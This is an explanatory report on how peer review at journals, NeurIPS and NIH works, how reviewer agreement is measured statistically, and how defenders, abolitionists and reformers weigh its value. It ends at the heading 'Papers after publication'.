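# Peer review as a signal of research quality: how much it tells us and how it fails

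## What peer review does and how its accuracy is measured

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers in the same field, usually before a journal publishes it, a conference accepts it or a funder pays for it. Reviewers (or referees) read the work, comment on it and often score it, and then an editor, conference chair or funding official decides. People who cannot judge the work themselves tend to take a favourable decision as a signal of quality. That signal is informative but noisy. Many studies have examined how informative it is, but most are descriptive, and experiments are scarcer. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found 52 published studies up to 2025 that tested a change inside a working review system.

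### One submission at a journal, a conference and a grant panel

Editorial staff at *Nature* read every submitted manuscript and promptly reject those they think have too little general interest, without outside review, according to the journal's *Policies and Processes*. They send the rest for formal review, typically to three reviewers. *Emerging trends in peer review* defines the classical arrangement as one in which reviewers stay anonymous and communicate with the authors and each other only through the editor. The editor reads the reports, decides which of the requested changes are essential, and accepts the paper, invites a revision or rejects it. Authors normally submit a revision with a point-by-point reply, and the editor may consult the reviewers again.

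NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, also judges full papers, but it follows a fixed calendar and uses numbers far more. Its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) sets out the steps. Authors submit at most nine pages of content, and review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. The organisers can reject a paper without review (a "desk rejection") if it breaks the format or anonymity rules. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers use the bids to help assign papers. Each reviewer then writes an assessment, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gives it an overall score from 1 to 6, and states a confidence from 1 to 5.

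An area chair oversees each paper's reviewers and recommends a decision. The chair asks reviewers to improve thin reviews and finds emergency reviewers when reviews are missing. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which chairs also had to write a first summary before authors replied. The summary tells authors which concerns they must answer to have a chance of acceptance and which they can leave alone. Under the timetable that NeurIPS (2026) published for both its main track and its Evaluations and Datasets track, reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June and authors saw the results on 22 July. Authors had five days to respond, with up to 10,000 characters per review, and could not submit a revised paper. Authors, reviewers and the chair then had a week of discussion, followed by another week without the authors. The area chair settles the decision with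 a senior colleague. NeurIPS advises chairs to pay more attention to the comments than to the scores, and a chair who overrules unanimous reviewers must justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review.

A grant panel judges research that has not been done yet. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how the agency does this. At least three panel members each write a critique of an application and score its likely overall impact from 1 to 9. The panel generally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary averages. After the discussion, every member enters a final score, including those not assigned to the application, and NIH averages the scores. Applicants see the critiques only after scoring is over, so they cannot respond beforehand as they could in a conference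 rebuttal. Programme staff weigh the score and written comments against their institute's priorities and draft a funding plan, and the institute's leadership makes the awards.

NIH is changing how many applications its panels discuss and may change how it reports their scores. In most meetings, panels will discuss only 30 to 35 percent of applications for the round that reaches its advisory councils in January 2027, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). NIH has already received more than 35,000 applications for that round. The middle third will remain eligible for funding without a discussion. In August 2026, NIH also proposed to stop releasing the final score and report only whether an application fell in the top quarter, in the second quarter or below. One of its reasons was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".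 The proposal is open for comment until 13 October.

Through the nineteenth century and well into the twentieth, editors and grant makers treated referee reports as optional (Baldwin 2018, *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of “Peer Review”*). Albert Einstein was offended to learn that a journal had sent his paper to a referee (Baldwin 2017, *Physics Today*). *Biomedical publishing* reports that *Science* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* did not use outside referees routinely until after the 1950s. *Nature* began requiring them only in 1973 (Baldwin 2015, *Credibility, peer review, and Nature, 1945–1990*). The familiar story that peer review began with the first scientific journal, the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, comes from a 1971 sociology paper by Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, and historians who re-examined the early journal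 found it mistaken (Baldwin 2024, *Peer review*).

### Four jobs that one verdict has to do

Editors and funders expect peer review to reject unsound work, rank sound work by importance, improve papers through criticism, and certify the result to people who cannot judge it themselves. Review can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A journal that rejected every faulty paper and then chose at random among the rest would certify soundness perfectly but rank nothing. Another journal might be very good at identifying important claims but never check the statistics.

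The NeurIPS overall score combines two of these jobs, checking soundness and judging merit, in one number. A 2 is for a paper with, for instance, technical flaws. Papers at 3 and 4 are both "technically solid", but the reasons to reject outweigh the reasons to accept at 3, and the reverse is true at 4. So the difference between 2 and 3 is largely soundness, and the differences above 3 are merit. An average of 3 could come from three reviewers who found the paper sound but dull, or from two who liked it well enough and one who found a broken proof.

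Reviewers can err by accepting a paper they should have rejected (a false accept) or rejecting one they should have accepted (a false reject). False accepts mainly harm outsiders who rely on acceptance as a sign of quality, while false rejects mainly harm authors with unusual ideas. A committee can trade one kind of error for the other by changing its standard for acceptance. Measuring whether review improves papers requires comparing them before and after review, which can't be done with scores alone.

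Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, point out that researchers have never agreed on what review is for or what makes a review good, which makes its success hard to assess. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* adds that some of the expectations conflict. A claim that peer review "works" or "fails" therefore needs to specify the purpose being judged. Boudreau, for example, concludes that review filters out unacceptable submissions more reliably than it ranks the better ones.

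### Agreement and correctness

Like any measurement, peer review can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely independent reviews of the same work agree. Validity is how closely the results track what the reviews are meant to measure, such as soundness or importance.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references they include. The committees would agree with each other, but their choices would have no merit. A more realistic case is a field in which everyone learned the same flawed statistical test. Three reviewers from that field would all pass a paper that used the test, and a fourth would not catch the mistake either. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors.

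Low reliability limits validity, because if two committees reach opposite verdicts on the same paper, and there is a right answer, one of them is wrong. Even so, Cortes and Lawrence warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They argue that committees will make mistakes, and that some variation in those mistakes may be welcome because a type of paper that one committee undervalues still has a chance with the next.

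### A model of a review score

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired NeurIPS in 2014, used a simple model to adjust that year's scores. It splits the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is the reviewer's leniency (some people score everything half a point high), and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper, beyond the other two terms. The model treats the three terms as independent, so the variance of the scores is the sum of their variances. In the 2014 data, $f_i$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ had about equal variances.

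Boudreau argues that some of the disagreement in $\epsilon$ is structured and informative rather than error, especially at the frontier of a field, because specialists with different training attend to different features of a paper. A theorist and an experimenter may score the same paper 5 and 2, both for good reasons. Cortes and Lawrence call $f$ "objective quality", but the data can show only that reviewers share it, so $f$ also includes any prejudice they have in common.

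The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + \text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

In an invented example, shared quality has a variance of 3, leniency 1 and personal opinion 6. The ICC is then 3/10, or 0.30. This is also the expected correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen reviewers of the same paper, since $f$ is the only component their scores share. If the organisers estimate each reviewer's leniency and subtract it, the ICC rises only to 3/9, or 0.33, because most of the variance in this example comes from $\epsilon$.

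Accept-or-reject verdicts need a different statistic, because two judges who both reject most papers will agree often by luck. Committees that each accepted 23.5 percent of submissions at random, the usual NeurIPS rate at the time, would still reach the same verdict on about 64 percent of them, as Cortes and Lawrence note. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ for the rate that chance would give,

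$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The score model yields a kappa once each judge has an acceptance threshold. If scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers with an ICC of 0.30 each accept the top quarter of papers, they agree on about 69 percent of papers. Chance alone would give 62.5 percent, so kappa is only about 0.17. The second reviewer accepts about 38 percent of the papers the first accepts. For whole committees, this share is called accept precision. All these figures describe the same pair of reviewers, but "69 percent agreement" sounds much better than "a kappa of 0.17". Studies of peer review report all of these measures, and comparing a percentage from one study with a kappa from another can easily mislead.

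### What more reviewers can and cannot fix

Averaging helps because personal opinions partly cancel. If $r$ is the reliability of one review, the Spearman-Brown formula, after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, gives the reliability of the average of $k$ reviews:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

In the invented case, where a single review has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.90/1.60, or about 0.56. The model gives the same answer, because averaging three reviews leaves the shared variance at 3 and cuts the remaining variance from 7 to 2.33, and 3/5.33 is also about 0.56. Each additional reviewer then adds less. Six reviewers reach 0.72, and a reliability of 0.90 would take 21, which is more than any journal editor will find.

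The formula assumes that reviewers judge independently. NIH panel members vote after hearing the same discussion, and NeurIPS reviewers can change their scores after reading each other's reviews. This makes their final scores more alike, so setting $k$ to the number of voters would overstate the reliability of the average.

Adding reviewers also doesn't reduce the errors they share. Suppose that of the 3 units of shared variance in the example, only 2 reflect real quality and 1 reflects a fashion that every reviewer follows but that is unrelated to quality. One reviewer's score then correlates with real quality at about 0.45, and the average of three at about 0.61. As more reviewers are added, the correlation approaches a limit of about 0.82, even though the reliability of their average approaches 1.

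### Substitutes for true quality

That last calculation is possible only because the example stipulates the real quality, which nobody knows when an actual paper is reviewed. Boudreau explains that a finished manuscript shows that the authors could carry out the study, but not whether the result is right or how widely it holds. Reviewers do not normally repeat the experiment or reanalyse the data. They judge plausibility and rigour from indirect signs, using existing knowledge to assess a claim that is supposed to go beyond it. They also have to judge the paper's importance before it can be known. Reviewers may even skip some of the checking they could do. At NeurIPS, a reviewer can be "fairly confident", a 3 out of 5, without having carefully checked the mathematics. In Boudreau's account a review is a prediction, and studies of its accuracy have to compare it with a later outcome or an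 artificial standard.

The most direct way to check a panel's decisions is to have a second panel judge the same submissions without knowing what the first decided. This requires no waiting and covers rejected papers as well as accepted ones. But it measures only reliability, and panels from the same community will share its blind spots.

Citations reflect the judgement of the wider field. Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations that papers from their conference had received after seven years, and took the logarithm of one plus the count because a few papers are cited far more than the rest. They defend citations as an objective measure produced by the research community, but concede that counts miss a paper's use in industry, public policy and education. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them, and acceptance at a famous venue can attract citations, so the decision to accept a paper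 can help cause the outcome it is supposed to predict. Many comparisons include only accepted papers, because rejected ones are harder to trace. The review scores of accepted papers lie close together, which weakens the correlation between scores and citations, an effect known as range restriction. A weak correlation among accepted papers is therefore compatible with a stronger one across all submissions.

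Replication, in which another team repeats a study, comes closer to testing whether a finding is true. It is expensive, so samples of replicated studies are small, and it suits experiments far better than theory. A replication can also fail because the second team made a mistake or because conditions differed in a way nobody noticed. Even a successful replication doesn't show that a finding is important.

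Researchers can test reviewers by inserting known errors into a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report. The count depends on which errors the researchers choose, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than those authors make unintentionally. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may also see no reason to list the remaining errors, and will then appear to have missed them.

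## Three views of what peer review is worth

Researchers who study peer review largely agree that its verdicts are noisy, but they disagree about how much that matters and what to do about it. Some think review is a coarse filter that works about as well as anyone could expect. Critics want journals to publish papers first and judge them afterwards. Reformers accept most of the critics' complaints but would redesign review rather than drop it.

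### A coarse filter that works

Boudreau makes the case for the filter in reply to critics who call review arbitrary. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Reviewers can only predict a paper's quality, so even in a healthy system well-qualified reviewers will disagree, and their scores will match later success only loosely.
2. The uncertainty is greatest at the frontier of knowledge, where few people have the relevant expertise. Flawed or empty submissions lie further back, and reviewers can judge them by standards that the whole field shares.
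3. Reviewers should therefore agree more about which submissions are unacceptable than about how to order the good ones, and experiments suggest that they do.
4. Many of the best-known demonstrations of unreliability used submissions that were already competitive, or counted reversals close to a cutoff, where a little noise changes many outcomes.
5. So peer review is a functioning institution that filters reliably and ranks poorly, and it ranks poorly because new knowledge is hard to judge.

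Boudreau does not treat all disagreement between reviewers as noise, because their specialised training affects which features of a paper they notice. In a settled area, common training makes their readings more alike. Reviewers near the frontier of research can reach opposite verdicts because of differences in background too fine for any list of research fields to record.

He has direct evidence for part of this. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2016, small random differences in how close a reviewer's expertise was to a proposal moved scores by nearly a point. So some of the disagreement follows a pattern. That doesn't show that both reviewers saw something true, because a prejudice common among close specialists would also produce one.

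Boudreau's evidence counts against the claim that review is a lottery. When independent reviewers scored the same grant proposals again, their average scores correlated with the original ones at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. His evidence that review filters well is weaker. In one test, reviewers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted in a manuscript, yet only 15 of 203 reviews recommended acceptance. Boudreau counts this as successful screening, but selective journals reject most papers, so a high rejection rate for a bad paper proves little without the rate for comparable sound ones. In another test, over 94 percent of 308 biomedical journals rejected a paper that *Nature* had already published. They were right to reject a duplicate, but this is little evidence of how they treat bad science.

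Boudreau also cites an audit of US National Science Foundation grants as evidence that reviewers reliably recognise proposals far below the cutoff, although he describes the unfunded proposals in that audit as close to the cutoff. He calls the overall pattern "suggestive rather than definitive" and acknowledges that the scoring scales may produce some of it. His synthesis covers only experiments published in peer-reviewed journals, so it leaves out trials that organisers reported only in conference papers or internal evaluations.

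### Publish first, judge later

*Peer review: a flawed process at the heart of science and journals* (2006) sets out the defects seen by Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, for 13 years. In *The rise and fall of peer review*, a December 2022 post on the blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni declared peer review a failed experiment. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), by the philosophers of science Heesen and Bright, compares the present system with a specific alternative. The three works give partly different reasons, but together they make the following argument.

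1. Reviewing takes up an enormous amount of researchers' time and delays their results.
2. Anyone who defends so expensive a practice should be able to show that it makes science better.
3. Nobody has shown this. Reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance would produce, miss most planted errors and rarely catch fraud.
4. Meanwhile, the label "peer reviewed" leads outsiders to trust work that nobody has thoroughly checked.
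5. Without review before publication, researchers would still read, criticise and build on each other's work, out of curiosity and a wish for recognition.
6. Journals should therefore stop making publication wait for review.

Smith reached the last step gradually. In 2006 he estimated that reviewing cost the *BMJ* about £100 for the average submission and close to £1,000 for a paper that went through the whole process. He also described a study by his predecessor, Stephen Lock, who chose papers by himself before the usual process ran and made much the same selection as it did. Smith suggested that one knowledgeable editor might be enough, but added that Lock had designed the process and appointed the people in it. He still thought then that the most important question was how to improve review. By 2010 he was writing under the headline *Scrap peer review and beware of “top journals”*. In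 the summary of a talk, *The Perils of Peer Review*, he argues that attempts at improvement had not succeeded, so journals should let "the market of ideas" decide.

Smith (2010), in *Classical peer review*, quotes Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, as saying that no regulator would allow peer review onto the market if it were a drug. The comparison puts the burden of proof on peer review's defenders. But drug trials have an agreed outcome, such as survival, while Smith acknowledges that studies of whether review improves papers lack an agreed definition of a good paper. The comparison is therefore less damning than it sounds, because some evidence of benefit is missing simply because nobody knew how to measure it.

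Mastroianni argues that peer review is such a large intervention that its effects should be obvious. He cites an estimate that scientists spend a combined 15,000 years on reviewing every year. Yet research productivity in many fields has been flat or falling for decades, and scientists rate Nobel-winning discoveries from before the spread of peer review at least as highly as later ones. Much else has changed since the Second World War, as he concedes, so it's impossible to tell from these trends whether peer review helped or harmed science.

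His evidence from scientists' own behaviour is more convincing. Authors usually send a rejected paper to the next journal without doing the extra work that reviewers asked for. Few journals publish the reviews, and hardly anyone wants to see them. Researchers also read and use preprints, which are papers posted online before review. This suggests that specialists place little weight on review in their own field. People outside the field can't check the methods themselves, so this evidence doesn't show whether review is useful to them.

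Mastroianni's most original argument applies even if defenders of peer review are right that it filters out bad papers. He distinguishes weak-link problems, in which the worst cases determine the result, from strong-link problems, in which the best ones do. Food safety is a weak-link problem, since one bad batch can poison people. Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem, because bad ideas eventually lose by being less useful, while progress depends on the few best ideas. If so, false accepts do science little harm, but false rejects can do a great deal. It would then matter more for peer review to recognise excellent papers than to remove bad ones.

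Some of the harm from bad papers, however, falls outside science. Mastroianni's own example is the paper that linked vaccines to autism, which a prestigious journal took twelve years to retract. He blames the journal's seal of approval for the damage. Critics worried that there would be many more such papers without review. Mastroianni replied in Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors* that there are already floods of terrible papers, and that readers learn to ignore them like junk mail. A researcher who knows the field plausibly can, but a parent deciding about a vaccine is much less likely to. Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, accepts that plenty of junk science gets into top journals but still concludes that scientists should strengthen the system rather than replace it.

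### Heesen and Bright's comparison

Under Heesen and Bright's proposal to replace review before publication, authors would post a paper in an open online archive when they judged it ready, and it would count as published immediately. Other researchers could comment, and authors could post revised versions. Journals would later select articles for curated collections, using reviewers if they wished. The proposal would not change grant panels.

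Heesen and Bright judge the two systems by which would produce more knowledge in less time, and they consider fairness only where it affects that. They then use the available evidence to assess which system does better on each of twelve aspects of scientific life.

Heesen and Bright conclude that abolishing peer review would be better on six of the issues they consider. Results would circulate sooner, so fewer people would duplicate work still under review. Researchers would decide for themselves how much time to spend reviewing. Any reviewer bias against women would disappear, along with the extra effort women put into papers because they expect it. Libraries would save money, since running an archive costs about $10 per article and publishing through a journal about £4,000. (Heesen and Bright admit that open-access publishing could achieve most of this saving without abolition.) Careers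 would depend less on "short-run credit", the prestige of the journal that accepts a paper, and more on "long-run credit", such as citations and awards. Editors would lose some power over what a field reads.

Heesen and Bright expect little change in four other aspects: sorting papers by merit, catching fraud, following fashion, and the long-run rewards that motivate scientists. Most defenders of peer review would base their case on sorting. Heesen and Bright argue that there are so many journals, with such varied standards, that knowing a paper passed review somewhere is uninformative. Any useful sorting must therefore come from the ranking of journals by prestige. But high-ranking journals retract more papers and publish more exaggerated effects, and the methods in their papers don't appear to be sounder. Reviewers also agree so little that they are unlikely to be detecting a common merit.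 Even perfect sorting might not help much, because the set of papers most useful to a researcher need not consist of the individually best ones.

Some of these claims are too strong. High-ranking journals may retract more papers partly because more people scrutinise what they publish. Agreement between reviewers is also not close to zero. Aczel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript correlated at 0.34 on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such reviews would have a reliability of about 0.61, which is modest but consistent with reviewers picking up a common signal.

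Heesen and Bright also respond to the defence that specialists disagree for good reasons. They know of no direct evidence that this explains the low agreement between reviewers. And if scientists do weigh a paper's virtues so differently, they question whether approval by a few reviewers is good evidence that anyone else will find it worth reading. This argument uses much of Boudreau's account of disagreement as a reason to doubt the reviewers' verdict. It works better against using peer review to rank papers than against using it to filter out flawed ones, because a reader who cares about different things from the reviewer still benefits from learning that a proof is broken.

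Heesen and Bright leave two issues undecided. The first is the value of the guarantee that review offers to journalists, officials and other outsiders. They suspect that it makes outsiders overconfident, but admit that nobody can predict what outsiders would rely on instead. The second is the Matthew effect, the tendency of famous scientists to receive more than their share of credit. A junior author can now win attention by getting into a prestigious journal. Without that route, readers might follow names they know. That would make citations, on which Heesen and Bright want careers to depend, a worse guide to merit. They reply that reviewers may already favour famous authors, and that no one has measured which system would be worse.

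The last step is to combine the twelve results in a table with a row for keeping review, a row for abolishing it, and a column for each aspect. The system that does better on an aspect scores one and the other scores zero. If the evidence favours neither, both score zero. All the ones are in the row for abolition. Because abolition is at least as good in every column, its advocates don't need to decide how much speed matters compared with, say, library budgets.

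The argument's weakness is that a zero in the table can mean either that the two systems do equally well or that nobody knows which does better. If journal review turned out to keep many false medical claims out of the news, that column would hold a one for keeping review. Someone would then have to weigh a misinformed public against faster publication, which is the kind of judgement the table was meant to avoid. Heesen and Bright are open about this uncertainty and claim only that abolition wins on present evidence. But an editor who has to decide must also consider how bad the unknown effects could be.

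In a published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, Rowbottom (2022) objects that they omitted the cost of changing systems, some ways review before publication may prevent bias, and the drawbacks of having many more published papers. Each objection suggests a possible advantage of keeping review, and a single real advantage would mean that changing systems is no longer at least as good on every count. The cost of changing is the hardest to dismiss because it can hardly be zero, although it might be small compared with decades of saved time.

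Heesen and Bright have also argued, with Marcus Arvan, that a crowd of readers would judge papers better after publication than a few reviewers do before it. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) draws on results from voting theory. In the simplest of these, if each judge is right more often than wrong and the judges err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of judges grows. But readers of a published paper can see who wrote it and what others have said about it, so they may not err independently, and many may make the same mistake.

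### Redesign by experiment

Reformers agree with much of the critics' diagnosis. One reformer is Nihar Shah, who wrote the 2022 survey *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review* for computer scientists.

1. Peer review has serious faults: reviewers disagree, miss major errors and sometimes favour certain authors, topics or institutions.
2. Researchers still get something from it. Reviewers keep up with their field, junior scientists learn how to assess work, and a field develops common standards.
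3. Many of the faults depend on things that organisers can change, such as who reviews, how many people do it, whether they see the authors' names and whether anyone else sees their reports.
4. Every proposed change has drawbacks as well as advantages, and the evidence is usually too thin to say which are larger.
5. Journals, conferences and funders should therefore test changes, in randomised trials where they can, and keep the ones that help.

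The drawbacks of reforming peer review are easy to underrate. Reviewers who must sign their reports may be more polite and careful, but also less willing to criticise powerful colleagues. Payment could attract reviewers, but only wealthy publishers can afford it. Asking reviewers to guess what the others will think could increase agreement, but Aczel and colleagues warn that it might discourage debate and make researchers in a field think alike.

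Aczel and colleagues are also less forgiving of disagreement between reviewers than Boudreau is. They say arguments between scientists can drive progress when they happen in public, after the competing theories and evidence have appeared. But reviewers usually disagree in private, before anyone else has read the paper, and the author has to satisfy them all, so may tailor the paper to two or three people who don't represent its eventual readers. Aczel and colleagues suggest that revisions should focus on points where reviewers agree or have special expertise, and they doubt the value of bringing in new reviewers for the second round.

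Boudreau's other two conclusions pose the main difficulty for reformers. Across the experiments he reviewed, changes to the system often altered what reviewers did but seldom what they concluded. Deadlines and payments brought in reviews sooner, for instance, while training and feedback made little difference to their quality. The choice of reviewer, however, did change verdicts. If he is right, organisers can make review faster and cheaper fairly easily, but matching reviewers to papers more carefully would probably improve accuracy more than instructing reviewers would.

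However, the record of failed reforms is short. Boudreau knows of only two published field experiments on incentives, and he says that experimenters have tried only a small part of what organisers could change. Good trials are also hard to run. Aczel and colleagues note that randomly assigning papers to different kinds of review could raise ethical concerns. Mastroianni adds that even someone with a successful reform would have to persuade nearly 30,000 journals to adopt it. This objection applies less to a large conference or funding agency, which can change the rules for thousands of submissions at once.

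Heesen and Bright also hope for more experiments, as does Boudreau. The practical dispute is largely about what journals should do until the results arrive.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the dispute arises because Boudreau's evidence mostly concerns single decisions, such as whether one journal's reviewers turn down a bad paper, while Heesen and Bright consider the whole literature. Authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere until some journal accepts it, so review could work well at every respectable journal and still keep very little out of print. Readers could then learn something about a paper from its acceptance by a particular journal, but not from the label "peer reviewed" alone.

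Six factual questions remain, and each side needs different answers.

| Question | To defend the filter | To justify publishing first | To justify redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers agree? | Yes on unacceptable papers, much less on the rest | So little that acceptance tells a reader almost nothing | Too little now, but more under better rules, and for good reasons |
| Do scores predict later results? | Low scores mark out poor work, even if high scores barely order the good papers | They add little to what readers could soon find out for themselves | Reviews contain more information than current decisions use |
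| Do reviewers catch errors? | They turn down flawed papers even when they don't name the flaws | They miss most serious errors and fraud, and the papers appear anyway | Specialists, checklists or access to data would catch many that reviewers now miss |
| What distorts the verdict? | Bias and manipulation change some decisions but leave the filter intact | Review favours famous authors and safe ideas at least as much as open publication would | The worst distortions come from rules that organisers can change |
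| Is it worth the cost? | Readers would lose more time without the filter than reviewers spend on it | Reviewing and delay cost science more than they save | Organisers can cut the cost without making decisions worse |
| How much can it improve? | A good deal in speed and filtering, much less in ranking | Too little to justify keeping it before publication | Enough to make decisions more accurate as well as faster |

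Experiments inside existing review systems can address most of these questions, but they can't show how readers would cope without review. The closest thing to a test comes from parts of mathematics and physics, where researchers already treat posting a paper online as publishing it. Heesen and Bright point out that science in those fields has not broken down, but in 2021 they knew of no detailed study comparing the effects of such changes.

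## How far reviewers of the same work agree

Two reviewers of the same manuscript agree only slightly more often than chance. Aczel and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.34 between reviewers, which matches the main result of the first meta-analysis on the subject. Grant reviewers usually agree somewhat less.

### Journal manuscripts

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found 84 studies of reviewer agreement published between 1966 and 2008. They could use 48, which covered 19,443 manuscripts, including some conference abstracts. Some studies reported on several journals or periods, so the 48 yielded 70 agreement coefficients: 35 intraclass correlations, 9 ordinary correlations and 26 kappas. The mean was 0.34 for the two types of correlation together and 0.17 for the kappas.

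The two means are closer than they look, because in the score model introduced earlier, an ICC of 0.34 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.20 when each reviewer accepts the top quarter of papers.

The mean of 0.34 may be too high or too low. To pool the two kinds of coefficient, Bornmann and colleagues took the square root of each ICC, left the correlations alone, averaged everything and squared the result. But a correlation between two reviewers' scores already corresponds to an ICC, so squaring it understates agreement in those nine cases. Publication bias probably inflates the mean. Larger studies found less agreement, with the expected coefficient falling from 0.40 for 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for 500, probably because small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement. Giving large studies much more weight lowers the mean to 0.23.

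Studies that did not describe the reviewers' rating scale, an omission Bornmann and colleagues take as a sign of poor quality, also reported more agreement. This finding is fragile because only four coefficients came from such studies. Discipline, decade and blinding made no detectable difference. The result for blinding means little, because only three coefficients came from reviews known to be double-blind.

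The result for discipline is more surprising, since many people expect natural scientists to agree more than social scientists. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, the sociologist Stephen Cole argues that agreement is low because every discipline lacks consensus at its research frontier, not because of bias or a defect in peer review.

The average of three such reviews has a reliability of about 0.61, which is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate sets of three reviewers. If a journal accepted the top quarter of papers by average score, the second set would pick about 54 percent of the papers the first set picked. If the reliability of a single review is 0.23 instead, the average of three has a reliability of 0.47 and the overlap is about 47 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin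 and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar overlap, roughly one-half, between two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers.

### Grant proposals

The Austrian Science Fund, Austria's main funder of basic research, sends each proposal to at least two reviewers abroad, who score it from 0 to 100. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 scores for 8,329 proposals from 1999 to 2009. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures agreement between reviewers, was 0.26 overall, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. The average of a proposal's scores, typically from two or three reviewers, had a reliability of 0.50. The applicant's age and gender made no detectable difference to agreement, and the sum requested made very little.

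*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of agreement at four Norwegian funders. The researchers published their predictions and methods before analysing 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The table applies the Spearman-Brown formula to the results so far, using 0.75 as a conventional threshold for good reliability.

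| Work under review | ICC of one review | Reliability of three reviews | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts, 48 studies | 0.34 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Austrian grants, all fields | 0.26 | 0.51 | 9 |
| Austrian grants, humanities | 0.32 | 0.58 | 7 |
| Austrian grants, biosciences | 0.18 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Norwegian grants, four funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 8 to 14 |

An ICC depends on how much the proposals differ as well as on how much the reviewers do. The Austrian figure was higher for the humanities than for the biosciences because the humanities proposals differed more, not because their reviewers disagreed less. In the model that Mutz and colleagues fitted, scores for the same proposal had a standard deviation of about 12.5 points in both fields, but the quality on which reviewers agreed varied by about 9 points between proposals in the humanities and only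 about 5 in the biosciences.

The two ways of measuring agreement can give very different results for the same funder. At the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health funder, reviewers' scores differed from an application's mean score by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest difference of any funder in the study. But the foundation also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its applications all received similar scores.

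The same problem may explain an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union scheme that funds researchers' training and mobility. It measures agreement by the average distance between scores and attributes the high agreement partly to the quality of the proposals, which was also high. If nearly every proposal is good, reviewers can give almost identical scores and still disagree about which is best.

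The most extreme result comes from Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), who reproduced the NIH review process and found no agreement among 43 reviewers of the same 25 applications, in either their scores or their written critiques. The reviewers also did not agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, even though they had all received the same instructions. But NIH eventually funded all 25 projects, so the experiment shows only that reviewers could not consistently separate strong applications from one another. It did not test whether they could recognise a hopeless one.

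Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, 25 funded and 25 unfunded in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They repeated the foundation's review by post with new reviewers. The Coles concluded that a second, equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25 to 30 percent of funding decisions. Since half of the proposals had received grants, tossing a coin would have reversed 50 percent. The result corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, well above the 0.17 for journals, but here each verdict combined several reviews. Stevan Harnad complained in a 1985 critique that the report in *Science* left out crucial details, some of which readers had to guess.

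### Do reviewers at least agree about bad work?

The case for peer review as a filter depends on reviewers agreeing about poor submissions, even if they can't rank the good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* seems at first to support this case. With a hypothetical cutoff score for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the best ones.

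Some of that gap may be chance agreement, since a strict threshold makes joint rejections common and joint approvals rare. The pattern reversed when the same study compared the scores themselves. Reviewers differed more on the poorer applications, for which they had a wider range of scores to choose from. For example, one reviewer might call an application fair and another deficient, but neither would fund it.

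Agreement on which applications to reject is enough for a filter, which only has to keep weak applications out. But high agreement on rejections is weak evidence that reviewers recognise bad work, unless it clearly exceeds what chance would produce given the share of applications that the threshold rejects.

### Papers after publication

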